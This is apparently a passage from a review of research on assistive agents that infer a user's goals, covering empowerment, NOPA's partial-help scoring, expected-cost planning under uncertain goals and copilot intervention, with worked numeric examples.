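Du and colleagues suggest combining goal inference, which is faster when it is right, with empowerment, which does not need a list of possible goals. They point out that switching to empowerment would have freed the people who were stuck beside a blocked goal. The assistant would need a way to detect that its inference had failed, such as the estimate of β that Zurek and colleagues use.

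Puig, Shu and colleagues (2023), in *NOPA*, move gradually from general to specific help. They argue that helping in a real home without any knowledge of the goal would often be counterproductive. Their assistant keeps a set of guesses about the goal, predicts what the person would do for each, and looks for intermediate steps that many of the guesses share. Leaving out the costs of moving things, it scores each step by

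value = share of the guesses that include the step × time the robot would save

Suppose a person has taken two forks from a cupboard. The robot estimates a 90% chance that they also need plates, but cannot tell whether they will eat at the dining table or the coffee table. Handing over the plates would save 10 seconds, which at 90% gives a value of 9. Putting them on the dining table would save 14 seconds, but only 45% of the robot's guesses include that step, so its value is 6.3. The robot therefore hands over the plates and leaves the choice of table to the person. Puig and colleagues report that, in simulated homes, this method significantly outperformed all the alternatives they tested.

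An assistant that infers goals can also preserve options without an empowerment term. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) compares two ways of acting when the user's goal is uncertain. One samples a goal according to its probability and pursues it. The other minimises the expected cost over all goals, as hindsight optimization does. When the fastest plan for the most likely goal would make another likely goal unreachable, the second method keeps both goals reachable.

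For example, suppose one goal has a probability of 70% and the other 30%. A plan that makes the second goal unreachable has a penalty of 5 if the first goal is correct and 1,000 if the second is, so its expected penalty is 303.5. A slower plan with a penalty of 8 for either goal is far better. By the same reasoning, an assistant that lists every cell as a possible goal should avoid putting a block on a cell that might be the goal. Some of the gridworld failures may therefore have come from how the assistant acted on its belief rather than from goal inference itself. But the calculation gives no weight to a goal that is missing from the list, whereas empowerment protects access to every cell.

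McMahan and colleagues suggest adding a belief about the user's goal to their method, so that the copilot could ignore unlikely goals when it decides whether to intervene. It could then correct more of the user's mistakes. But if the inference wrongly ruled out the true goal, the copilot could again override a user who was steering correctly toward it.
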